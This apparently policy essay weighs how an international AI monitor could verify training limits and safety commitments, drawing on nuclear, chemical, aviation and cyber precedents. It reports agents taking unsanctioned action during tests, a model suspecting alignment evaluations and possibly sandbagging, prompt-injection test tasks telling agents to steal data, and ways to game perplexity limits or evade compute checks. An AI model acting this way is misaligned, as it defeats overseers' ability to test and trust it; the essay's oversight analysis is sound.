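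ICAO published its warning about Thailand in June 2015. Japan and South Korea had already blocked new flights by Thai airlines that spring. In December the US Federal Aviation Administration downgraded Thailand, which prevented its airlines from adding American routes. The EU looked at the same problems and chose not to ban Thai airlines. Thailand rewrote its rules and rechecked its airlines, and ICAO lifted the warning in October 2017. The American downgrade lasted until 2025. One audit led to different penalties in different markets, and each regulator decided for itself when Thailand had done enough.

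This system works fast because nobody has to assemble a majority before acting, but only large markets can use it. The EU could ban all of Indonesia's airlines in 2007 and expect a response, but an Indonesian ban on European airlines would probably have hurt Indonesia more than Europe.

### Why do states comply?

Political scientists have two main explanations for why states breach treaties. In *On Compliance* (1993), the American lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes argue that states mostly try to keep the treaties they sign. When states fail, it is usually because the treaty is unclear, the government lacks money or skills, or change takes longer than the negotiators expected. Sanctions are expensive to impose and rarely used, so the Chayeses think a treaty body should spend its effort on openness, settling disagreements and practical help.

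In their reply, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accept that compliance is high but think this proves little, because many treaties require roughly what states would have done anyway. A treaty that requires a real sacrifice gives states a reason to cheat, so it will last only if the expected punishment outweighs the gain from cheating.

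Suppose that secretly exceeding a limit on AI training is worth $10 billion to a country, and inspectors would catch it half the time. If every detected breach were punished, the penalty would have to exceed $20 billion to deter the country. If political allies blocked punishment in four cases out of five, the chance of punishment would fall to one in ten, and the penalty would have to exceed $100 billion. Even if inspectors caught every breach, the penalty would still have to exceed $50 billion, because allies would block most punishments.

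Russia's CFC case fits the Chayes account best. Russia reported its own breach, which was caused by a lack of money, and funding largely resolved it. The case also counts against a strong version of the reply, since closing the factories was a real sacrifice. Romania and Libya fit the Chayes account when their cases were referred, because both governments had already decided to disclose their breaches.

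North Korea and Assad's Syria both lied about weapons they thought they needed to survive, and technical advice would not have changed their minds. These cases only partly support Downs and his colleagues. Neither government faced a large and certain penalty early on, so their cheating fits the theory, but the cases don't show whether heavier penalties would have stopped them. North Korea has also kept its weapons through years of severe sanctions.

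Iran is the most useful case because it first complied and later stopped. Sanctions helped bring it into negotiations, as the penalty account predicts. It kept to the limits while doing so brought relief from sanctions, and began to break them after the United States took most of that relief away. A penalty works as pressure only if the other side believes that it will end. Aviation seems to combine the two accounts most successfully. Thailand knew what it had to fix and what it would get back, and it had no interest in running unsafe airlines.

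### When a permanent member is the suspect

The Security Council can impose sanctions only if at least nine of its 15 members vote in favor and no permanent member (the United States, Russia, China, France or the United Kingdom) votes against. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions. A permanent member found in breach could therefore veto sanctions against itself. The United States and China are permanent members and have most of the leading AI developers, so a referral to the Council could not force either country to comply.

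The veto can also shut down the monitor. In 2017 Russia repeatedly vetoed an extension for a joint UN and OPCW team that had blamed Syria, Russia's ally, for a sarin attack. In March 2024, when Russia was buying arms from North Korea, it vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that tracked breaches of the sanctions on that country.

Other governments partly worked around both vetoes. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, and the team they created made the finding that led to Syria losing its vote. Eleven countries set up their own monitoring team for North Korea in October 2024. It publishes reports, but it has no UN mandate, and Russia and China can dismiss it as a Western project.

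The mechanism that brought back sanctions on Iran deals with the veto more directly by making punishment the default. Russia and China could not use their vetoes and needed a majority to stop the sanctions. But the permanent members had to agree to that rule in advance, and they would be much less likely to accept it for themselves than they were for Iran. Even with the rule in place, the Council had no way to make Russia apply the sanctions.

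States can exclude a violator from their markets without a UN vote. In April 2022 the EU banned 21 Russian airlines on safety grounds, and the United States downgraded Russia's regulator, after Russia let its airlines fly hundreds of foreign-owned planes without valid certificates. Russia could not veto either decision. But it did not change course, because European and American airspace was already closed to its airlines over the war in Ukraine and the new measures added little pressure.

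Publication worked better with China. In 2018 scientists reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical used to make insulating foam, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. In 2019 a second team traced much of the increase to eastern China. Although no treaty body had found China in breach, the Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted producers, and global emissions soon fell sharply. But the evidence came from air samples taken in other countries, so China could not hide it by refusing access, and the government had very little to lose by stopping a few illegal foam factories.

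## What powers would an AI monitor need?

An AI monitor's powers should follow from its task. A body that publishes scientific assessments can manage with good staff and a right to ask questions. A body that checks whether developers keep their safety commitments needs to see their unpublished test results and internal records. One that verifies compliance with a limit on training has to count chips, enter data centres and search for undeclared sites. Inspectors could count chips and read power meters today, but most methods of finding out what the chips computed still need years of work.

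### Three mandates

| | Publish a scientific assessment | Confirm that developers keep safety commitments | Confirm that nobody exceeds a training limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Research, incident reports, data that companies volunteer | Test results, safety plans, incident records, the model itself | Where chips are, what they run, intelligence on hidden sites |
| Access | A right to ask questions and publish refusals | Staff, records and unreleased models of known companies | Data centres, chip factories and suspected sites in every member state |
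| Staff | Scientists and editors | Model testers, auditors, interviewers | Resident inspectors, chip engineers, intelligence analysts |
| Secrecy rules | Care with unpublished data | Secure laboratory, logged access, penalties for leaks | The same, plus protection for military sites and sources |
| Enforcement | None | Publication and referral to a national regulator | Orders to stop a run, loss of chips, sanctions by states |

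The UN's scientific panel can already publish independent assessments, but it has no right to question companies. Governments could give it that right, and let it list the companies that declined to answer, without giving up much themselves.

An international monitor could combine reports of AI incidents from different companies, which national regulators do not do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 countries that matter as markets or regulators but have no leading AI developer. It found that every duty to report an AI incident in these jurisdictions requires one company or agency to report on its own system, and that no law creates a body to combine the reports. Suppose five developers each learn of three cases in which an AI agent deleted a customer's files. Each developer might dismiss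 its three cases as a minor fault, while a monitor that received all 15 would suspect a common cause. The monitor would need governments to require companies to send it copies of their incident reports.

Checking safety commitments is harder, partly because many are too vague to break. An auditor can easily check a promise to run a named test before every release, but not a claim such as "We test our models thoroughly". In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies signed what they called a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, criticises it for leaving audits to the companies' own boards and naming no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. A monitor could be that authority, provided it chose which records to read. If a company ran 400 tests and picked 40 to show, the auditor would see mainly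 favourable results.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, comes closest to this work. But according to Schwab and colleagues, it has no statutory mandate and tests only the models that companies choose to submit. Its experience also shows why a monitor's laboratory would have to contain the agents it tests as well as keep out spies. In July 2026, the institute disclosed 19 events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people during tests.

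A monitor would need the most power to enforce a limit on AI training. Auditing safety commitments involves a few known companies, but enforcing a limit also requires ruling out secret projects. The IAEA's failure in Iraq showed how little a correct declaration reveals about undeclared sites.

The most detailed design comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks AI far beyond human ability would probably cause human extinction. Their draft treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations (single calculations) and requires advance approval for runs above 10²².

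That is a severe limit. Suppose the 100,000 chips in the earlier example were H100s, a common Nvidia chip, working at half their top speed. They would pass the limit in under six hours, and in ninety days they would perform about 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations, some 380 times the limit. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. Under a looser limit, inspectors would have fewer sites to watch but would need much the same powers.

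### What inspectors could check

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI through its hardware, ranging from usable now to speculative. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could check on each other. It also covers whistleblowers, who are not on Ansari's list. The table combines the two papers.

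| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre inspection | How many chips are there, and of what type | Now |
| Power metering | Roughly how many chips are running | Now |
| Cloud companies' records | Who rented which chips, and for how long | Now, but not for privately used data centres |
| Whistleblower channels | Hidden sites and false records | Now, if the law protects people |
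| Chip registry | Which chips exist and who holds them | Near term |
| Remote location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Near term |
| Verifiable training records | Whether a declared run is what really happened | Needs research |
| Meters built into chips | How many operations a chip performed | Needs research |
| Secure joint tests of models | What a rival's model can do, without revealing its design | Needs research |

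Ansari points out the awkward pattern in these ratings. The methods that a treaty most needs are the least mature.

A registry would number each advanced chip and track it from manufacture to destruction. Under the draft treaty, governments would have 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025). They would update the registry every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

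A monitor could check a chip's location by sending it a coded question and timing the reply. If the reply arrives within four milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 km away, because light cannot make a longer round trip in that time. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could do this for under $1 million over several years. But a thief who extracted the chip's secret key could make another machine answer in its place.

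Chips sold before the registry existed are the main gap. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find data centres with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. Running at half their maximum speed, 1,000 H100s would reach the draft's limit in just over three weeks. A government could therefore break this rule at a site that its rivals might never notice.

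*Telling training from other work.* Software can recognise AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic. In one test it was right 95% of the time, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Even without disguise, it could produce many false alarms. Suppose a country runs 2,000 large computing jobs a month and 20 of them are AI training. If the software errs 5% of the time in each direction, it will flag 19 of the training runs and 99 other jobs, so about five out of six flags will be false alarms.

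*Records of training runs.* Scher and Thiergart describe a form of accounting where the operator records what every chip does and shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a secret run. In the earlier example, 150,000 chips worked for ninety days, or 324 million chip-hours, and the declared run used 216 million. If the operator can document customers' work for another 100 million, it has explained 97.5% of the total, but the remaining 8 million chip-hours are enough for 14 runs at the draft's limit. To rule out even one, the operator could leave no more than about 560,000 chip-hours (0.17% of the total) unexplained. The IAEA has a similar problem at large plutonium plants.

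The operator could also invent records, so inspectors would pick some at random and rerun the computations. If 2.5% of the records were false and rerunning a false record always exposed it, 100 checks would have a 92% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.17% were false, the chance would fall to 16%, and inspectors would need about 1,300 checks to reach 90%. They would also need a computer that both sides trust with the code, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order.

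A violator could instead split one training run across many small sites. Ansari notes that companies have already trained modest models across continents over ordinary internet connections. As one defence, inspectors could let a group of 128 chips exchange data quickly with one another but make their outside connection too slow for training, though fast enough to answer customers' questions. Inspectors would need physical access to do this, but would not need to see anyone's code.

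A tamper-resistant meter on each chip would make much of this accounting unnecessary. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough data centres to have the new chips. Even if manufacturers had started in April 2026, the meters would not be widespread enough until late 2031 at the earliest. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about a separate security processor that engineers could add to existing chips, with a design that could be tested in under two years. Either way, Ansari thinks the hardware only has to reveal tampering, as an IAEA seal does, not withstand every attack. The delay matters because a few companies make nearly all advanced chips today, and a monitor would have much less leverage if production spread.

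Until then, people can substitute for technology. The United States keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and a monitor could do the same at the largest data centres.

*Whistleblowers.* Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to building the most advanced models. A secret project would need some of them. If 200 people knew about it and each had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 87%. If fear cut each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance of at least one report would fall to 18%. The draft treaty therefore bans retaliation, cancels secrecy agreements that would stop people reporting, and offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. These protections would be worth having even without a limit on training, because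 an auditor of safety commitments also depends on people who know which records are missing.

All these methods concern training, and checking how people use a finished model is harder. Scher and colleagues could largely set this problem aside in August 2025, because models then did not seem able to speed up AI research much on their own. That judgement is now out of date, since AI does a growing share of the leading laboratories' research. A treaty written today would also have to provide for monitoring some uses of existing models.

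### What should a limit measure?

Regulators like to count computing operations because they can estimate the number before a training run begins. But as algorithms improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, so a fixed limit becomes less strict. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. Within a few years, clusters too small to require registration could train models as capable as those the draft bans. The draft therefore also bans research that makes general-purpose training more efficient.

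In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) also prefer to limit computing power, arguing that capability tests cannot find dangers nobody thought to test for. They would still use a broad set of these tests to adjust the limit. If a new model matched an older one while using half the computing power, experts would know that the limit had become too loose.

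On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing one. Their suggested measure, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text.

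To calculate it, a tester gives the model a text and notes the probability *p* that the model assigned to each word that actually came next. (In practice, models work with fragments of words.) For *N* words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*).

If a model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity would be 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

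Perplexity is attractive to a monitor because it costs little to measure and gives a number instead of a verdict. It also improves whether a developer uses more chips or better methods, so it would register progress that a count of operations misses. But scores are comparable only if the tester uses the same text for every model and adjusts for the different ways models split text into tokens. Somebody must also decide what perplexity corresponds to a given distance above human ability.

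Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also argued that using it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training process rewards success.

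Gaming is a particular danger because companies normally want their models to score well, but under a limit they would want an advanced model to look mediocre. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 80% every time, for a perplexity of 1.25. Its developer could add a step that flattens this to 50%. The perplexity would rise to 2, although the model would still rank the same word first and could write exactly the same text. Inspectors with the weights and the code could detect this, but they would also have to confirm that the model they tested was the one in use. A perplexity limit would therefore still require intrusive inspections.

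Kaplan's objection about reinforcement learning is harder to answer. Reinforcement learning on long tasks can make a model much better at them than another model that predicts text equally well, so a limit on perplexity alone would not prevent such gains. The draft treaty at least counts reinforcement learning as training, and it caps further training of older models at 10²³ operations.

Perplexity looks more useful for adjusting a limit on computing power than for replacing it, because inspectors can count chips before a training run starts but can measure perplexity only once there is a model to test. Any measure will restrict some companies more than others, so OpenAI and Anthropic both have a stake in which measure is chosen, and that is a good reason for someone else to make the decision.

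### Testing a model that suspects a test

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

This figure does not show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. Its significance depends largely on how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use. If it did so in 90% of real tasks too, the suspicion would hardly help it tell tests from real work. If it did so in only 5%, suspicion would be 19 times as common in tests as in real work, and a model could behave well mainly when someone was checking.

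A monitor that checks safety commitments should not rely on tests alone. A failed test is still good evidence, because a model that helps design a weapon when it suspects a test would probably help a real customer too. A pass is now much weaker evidence, especially about behaviour, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use. A model might also hide an ability by performing badly on purpose. The monitor therefore needs logs of real use, incident reports and interviews with staff, and it should build tests from real tasks where it can. This makes monitoring more intrusive, because the logs contain customers' private data.

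This is less of a problem for a monitor of a training limit, because a model's behavior does not affect the number of chips in a building.

### Who decides, and who can say no?

The draft treaty has two main organs. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, sets policy and the budget. A Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General does the daily work. Before a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations starts, the developer's government must hand over the code and data for review, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing, on site. If the Council orders an inspection of a suspected site, the host country must open it within 24 hours. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

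The Council acts only by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body. The Director-General can tighten a threshold alone in an emergency, but only for thirty days. If the Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, require a state to give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member may take "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres.

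These rules would let the United States or China block an inspection on its own territory and a finding against itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote against it. Scher and colleagues partly make up for these vetoes by letting the two powers, but not smaller members, run their own verification and see everything the technical body learns. Their proposed Council would also review protective actions afterwards, so a Council member that bombed a data centre could veto criticism of the attack.

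An agreement of this kind would not work without both countries, and neither is likely to join a body that it cannot restrain. A middle course would be to let an inspection go ahead unless both Council members objected. Neither could then block an inspection of itself without the other's agreement, but together they could still stop a frivolous request.

None of the draft's 15 articles gives the coalition or its technical body legal personality, and none protects inspectors from lawsuits. A court might infer personality because members would have to give the technical body reports and access. But it might also doubt that a coalition has a will separate from its members' if two governments can stop it from acting. The draft leaves many details to annexes, and one of them could settle the matter.

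Al Ramiah and colleagues put more of the enforcement into the hardware. Their "pause button" combines several controls:

- chips that stop at a set number of operations or need a renewable licence to run;
- a registry of chips, and identity checks on buyers;
- export controls and quotas on chip production;
- audits of supply chains and computing logs, with fines or seizure of illicit chips.

An expert panel would revise the threshold regularly, and regulators would have the power to change it quickly. A chip that stops by itself needs no vote after a violation, which avoids the delays that have spoiled many referrals to the Security Council. But whoever issues the licences could also switch off another country's data centres, and Ansari expects many states to find that unacceptable. Al Ramiah and colleagues concentrate on the controls and build on others' work for the diplomacy and institutions.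 A separate treaty would have to establish who can shut down chips, by what vote, and with what legal personality.

Two law professors, Martin and Kelly, have argued that the main powers should want such a system. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), they argue that mutual restraint in the "AI race" is the rational choice for both the United States and China. The companion article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), adds that governments can constrain the development and release of advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

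How reliably a monitor must catch cheating depends on how much a country could gain by it. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to each country and a race is worth 1. A country that cheats successfully gets 4, but if its rival catches it in time, the race resumes and it gets 1. If the probability of being caught in time is *p*, cheating is worth 4 − 3*p* on average, so restraint is better once *p* exceeds one third, which even a mediocre monitor could achieve. If successful cheating were worth 10, the monitor would have to catch about 78% of cheats in time. People who expect the winner of the race to gain a decisive advantage, who are often those most worried about AI, therefore have reason to require far better inspection than people who do not.

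### Why a monitor depends on national agencies

An international body cannot raid or fine a company unless national law authorises it. The draft treaty therefore requires every member to create or empower an agency to penalise banned research, and it relies on domestic authorities to find small clusters of chips.

Few countries have an agency ready for the job. Schwab and colleagues counted 144 public bodies that deal with AI in the 20 jurisdictions they studied. Governments created 31 of them specifically for AI, and only four of those have enforcement powers: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan commissioner's office that so far exists only in a bill. Eleven jurisdictions have an AI safety institute or something similar, but none of these institutes has enforcement powers, so an institute that finds a dangerous model has to persuade someone else to act.

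The law is equally limited. The researchers found 136 provisions on testing or verifying AI, only six of them binding. Two of those six apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea, though the study's abstract counts only the EU provision. Ninety of the 136 let organisations assess themselves, and 30 allow for an independent assessor. Governments that require tests seldom specify what counts as a pass.

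Nearly half of the 144 bodies have enforcement powers, but most of these are older regulators of banks, data or online platforms. A bank supervisor that receives a warning about a model can make banks stop using it, probably within weeks. But it has no authority over a developer abroad and would do nothing about a training run.

The power to stop a developer lies mainly in Washington and Beijing, which the study does not cover. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. No international monitor could have done that. The episode also shows how blunt national power can be, since customers everywhere lost the models at once. A treaty could make that power more precise by requiring each member to have one agency that can demand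 records, enter a site and suspend a single training run. Each member would also have to tell the monitor what it did about each finding.

### Objections and safeguards

| Objection | Safeguard on offer | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors will leak secrets | They work on site, log their access and may not remove data | Washington and Beijing still see everything the technical body learns |
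| Governments will abuse the powers | Narrow purposes, public reasons for any attack, review afterwards | A Council member can veto criticism of itself |
| Research will slow down | Exemptions for medicine, self-driving cars and other specific uses | Work on more capable general models stops |
| The monitored will capture the monitor | States pay for it, and rivals check each other | The two main targets also provide the money and choose the Director-General |
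| Risk will move elsewhere | Supervised access to computing for those who need it | People have already downloaded many models |

The most serious practical objection to the draft treaty is that secrets could leak, and the treaty's own rules increase that risk. An American developer whose training run needed approval would have to show its code and data to Chinese inspectors. Companies could reasonably accept chip counts and sealed cameras but refuse to share code and data. Secure joint testing might eventually solve the problem, because the tester would see only the results. Until it works between rival states, a monitor could check a limit using only chip counts, power readings and restricted cables, which would make cheating easier but expose far fewer secrets.

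Scher and colleagues answer the fear of authoritarian abuse by arguing that, without a treaty, control of a superintelligence could rest with between one and ten people. This is persuasive to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but others will see governments tracking researchers and restricting publications to prevent a distant danger. Whether slower research seems justified also depends on how soon someone expects superintelligence. A monitor that only audits safety commitments bans nothing, so it avoids most of this disagreement.

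Capture could also happen through recruitment. If only a few thousand people understand the most advanced models, most good inspectors will have worked for the companies they inspect, and many will hope to return. The monitor could pay well, bar staff from handling their former employer's files and make them wait before going back, but the two restrictions would shrink an already small pool of candidates.

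Finally, restrictions can push activity out of sight. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points out that countries without large data centres depend on models that anyone can download, and that smugglers moved at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Researchers have also removed a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents, which no limit on operations would catch. Gomes still favours an international body with a role like the IAEA's, together with hardware safeguards and supervised access for poorer countries. Countries would have a reason to admit inspectors if they received computing power in return.

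## Is a standing institution better than a working group?

A standing institution is better at work that staff must repeat every year, such as inspecting sites or collecting the same figures from each country. A working group is better for questions that governments do not yet know how to answer, because they can set up the group quickly and let it lapse if it fails. Neither helps much when a powerful government does not want a result. The UN's talks on cyber security are a useful test because governments relied on working groups for 21 years before choosing a permanent forum.

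### Eight groups on cyber security

Russia brought the subject to the General Assembly in 1998, and the first group of governmental experts met in 2004. Each group had officials from 15 to 25 countries, who met in private and could adopt a report only by consensus. From 2019 the Assembly also set up open-ended working groups, which any member state could join.

| Group | Members | Result |
|---|---|---|
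| Experts, 2004–2005 | 15 | No agreed report |
| Experts, 2009–2010 | 15 | A short report calling for further talks |
| Experts, 2012–2013 | 15 | Agreement that international law applies to what states do online |
| Experts, 2014–2015 | 20 | Eleven voluntary norms, including one against damaging critical infrastructure |
| Experts, 2016–2017 | 25 | No agreed report |
| Experts, 2019–2021 | 25 | Detailed guidance on the norms |
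| Open-ended, 2019–2021 | All UN members | Wider endorsement of the earlier agreements |
| Open-ended, 2021–2025 | All UN members | A directory of emergency contacts and a plan for a permanent forum |

The 2017 failure came from a dispute over how international law applies, including whether a state may answer a cyberattack in self-defence. Governments waited two years before starting again, compared with more than four after the 2005 failure. In 2018 the United States and Russia disagreed about what kind of group should come next, so the Assembly created the group each wanted, and many of the same diplomats discussed the same subject in both.

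The groups still achieved a good deal. Each started from its predecessors' reports, so agreements outlasted the groups that reached them. When the expert format failed, governments could try another. But no group had the job of checking whether states followed the eleven norms, and every new group needed a new mandate.

In July 2025 the last working group agreed by consensus to replace itself with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism. It has an annual plenary, thematic groups that meet between plenaries, and a review every five years. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes it as a forum for state-led discussions. It therefore has no inspectors, and it still decides by consensus.

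The first full plenary took place in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026, after an organisational session in March. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* reports that governments adopted the agenda for 2026 and 2027 without objection. The chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, named Australia and Egypt to lead a thematic group on threats to critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands to lead one on helping countries protect themselves. Some states, including Nicaragua and Venezuela, wanted all members to elect or approve these leaders. States also objected to the accreditation of several outside organisations.

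These disputes are a poor guide to what the Global Mechanism will achieve, since any new body has to settle its procedures. The advantage of a permanent body is that its members should not have to settle them again every few years. By mid-November, López had assembled a pool of experts and sent out questions for the thematic groups. Agreeing on self-defence will be harder than settling procedure, and the governments that failed to agree on it in 2017 may not manage to in a permanent forum either.

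### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and has no end date, but it created no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, part of which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992.

Members tried to fix this with temporary groups. In 1992 and 1993 a group of experts examined 21 possible ways of verifying the ban. A second group began negotiating a protocol in 1995, and by 2001 its chair had a complete draft with declarations, visits to laboratories and an organisation to run them. The United States rejected the draft that July, arguing that inspectors would not catch cheats and that visits would expose military and commercial secrets. In December it proposed ending the group's mandate, and the group never met again.

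The convention had no dedicated support unit until 2006, when members created one with three staff. They added a fourth post in 2022, but the unit is still less than a hundredth the size of the OPCW. It collects members' annual declarations but cannot verify them. The 2022 conference also set up a working group whose subjects included verification. In December 2024 that group failed to reach consensus on new mechanisms for scientific advice and international cooperation, which are much less intrusive than inspections.

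This history is only partly a warning against working groups, though supporters of standing institutions often treat it as one. The group that failed in 2001 had designed a standing inspectorate, and a government that objected to the inspections blocked it. The temporary format did make the failure more damaging, because if the convention had already had a permanent scientific staff, they could have gone on testing verification methods until the politics changed.

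### Autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. A formal expert group first met in 2017. In 2019, members endorsed eleven guiding principles. In 2023, they asked the group to draft elements of an instrument without deciding whether it would be binding.

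Many governments wanted to go further in 2026. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported that 163 countries had voted in October for a UN resolution on the subject. Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries had wanted 25 days and a draft in 2027.

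The convention's members chose a weaker option in Geneva that November. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), they gave the expert group two more years to write an instrument but put off deciding whether it would be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Campaigners had counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding text. But the United States preferred voluntary norms, Russia argued that existing law was enough, and the consensus rule allowed either to block a treaty mandate.

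The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. Both reactions are reasonable, because the group can now write a full text, but by the end of 2028 governments will have been discussing these weapons for more than 14 years. A permanent forum with the same consensus rule could have been just as slow.

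### The looser AI arrangements

National AI institutes cooperate through a network that has no founding treaty. Governments launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. China is not among its ten members, which are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the network's evolving priorities and announced that Britain would coordinate its work. A treaty organisation would normally have had to amend its founding treaty to change its name.

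The network has run three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, in 2024, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second, which tested whether models followed safety rules in different languages. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) does not list the United States among the participants. The United States is also missing from the list for the third test but was still a member in July 2026, so members can evidently skip a test without leaving the network.

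The third test covered AI agents. In one part, testers gave two models about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, using simulated tools so that nothing they did could cause real harm. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe three kinds of task:

- a user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport;
- a user makes an innocent request, but a file the agent opens contains hidden instructions to steal data or money;
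- a user makes an innocent request that is easy to handle unsafely, such as posting a set of messages when one of them contains a password.

The agents did badly in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. One model behaved safely in about 57% of tasks in its best language, and the other in about 35%. Two more models, acting as judges, disagreed with human assessors about 23% and 28% of the time. In the cyber security part, technical faults affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks that agents failed, so some of those failures may be weak evidence of the agents' abilities.

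A future monitor would need to know these findings before relying on automatic judges. But the network was studying test methods and did not name the models in its published results, so nobody can use those results to hold a developer to account.

The members have also begun to agree on standards. By early 2026 they had agreed that evaluators should report their uncertainty and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records that they had not settled how much to reveal about dangerous capabilities. Their first best-practice guide followed in July, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide took 20 months, which is quick for an agreement among ten governments, but it is not binding.

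The AI summits are looser still, with no permanent secretariat and a theme chosen by each host. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, followed by South Korea in 2024, France in 2025 and India in 2026. Britain's was a safety summit, France's an "action" summit and India's an "impact" summit. Changing the theme let hosts bring in countries that cared more about jobs or access to AI than about catastrophic risks, but it also made it easy to drop unfinished business. At Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks in time for the Paris summit. Several did, but no summit office was responsible for checking the frameworks or pursuing the companies that were late.

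### Comparing the two

Working groups usually start sooner. At Bletchley, governments backed a scientific report on advanced AI, and a team of experts under Yoshua Bengio published an interim version six months later. UN members agreed on their own AI panel in September 2024, and its preliminary report appeared 21 months later. A treaty body can take longer. States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and the OPCW opened in 1997. But the IAEA started work in 1957, nine months after governments approved its Statute, so a treaty body can start quickly if the main powers want it.

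It is less clear which adapts better. Governments can give each new working group a different task, as they did with the cyber groups. The IAEA took six years after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme to get a stronger model protocol, and each state then had to accept it separately. But a body with staff and regular meetings can react to an emergency without waiting for governments to negotiate a new group. The FATF issued its first rules on terrorist financing seven weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

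Standing bodies have a clear advantage in expertise and memory. When Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons, an OPCW team reached Damascus on 1 October 2013, four days after the organisation's Executive Council approved the plan. The inspectors already worked together and had agreed procedures. To investigate a suspected biological attack, by contrast, the UN Secretary-General would have to assemble a team from lists of experts that governments have nominated.

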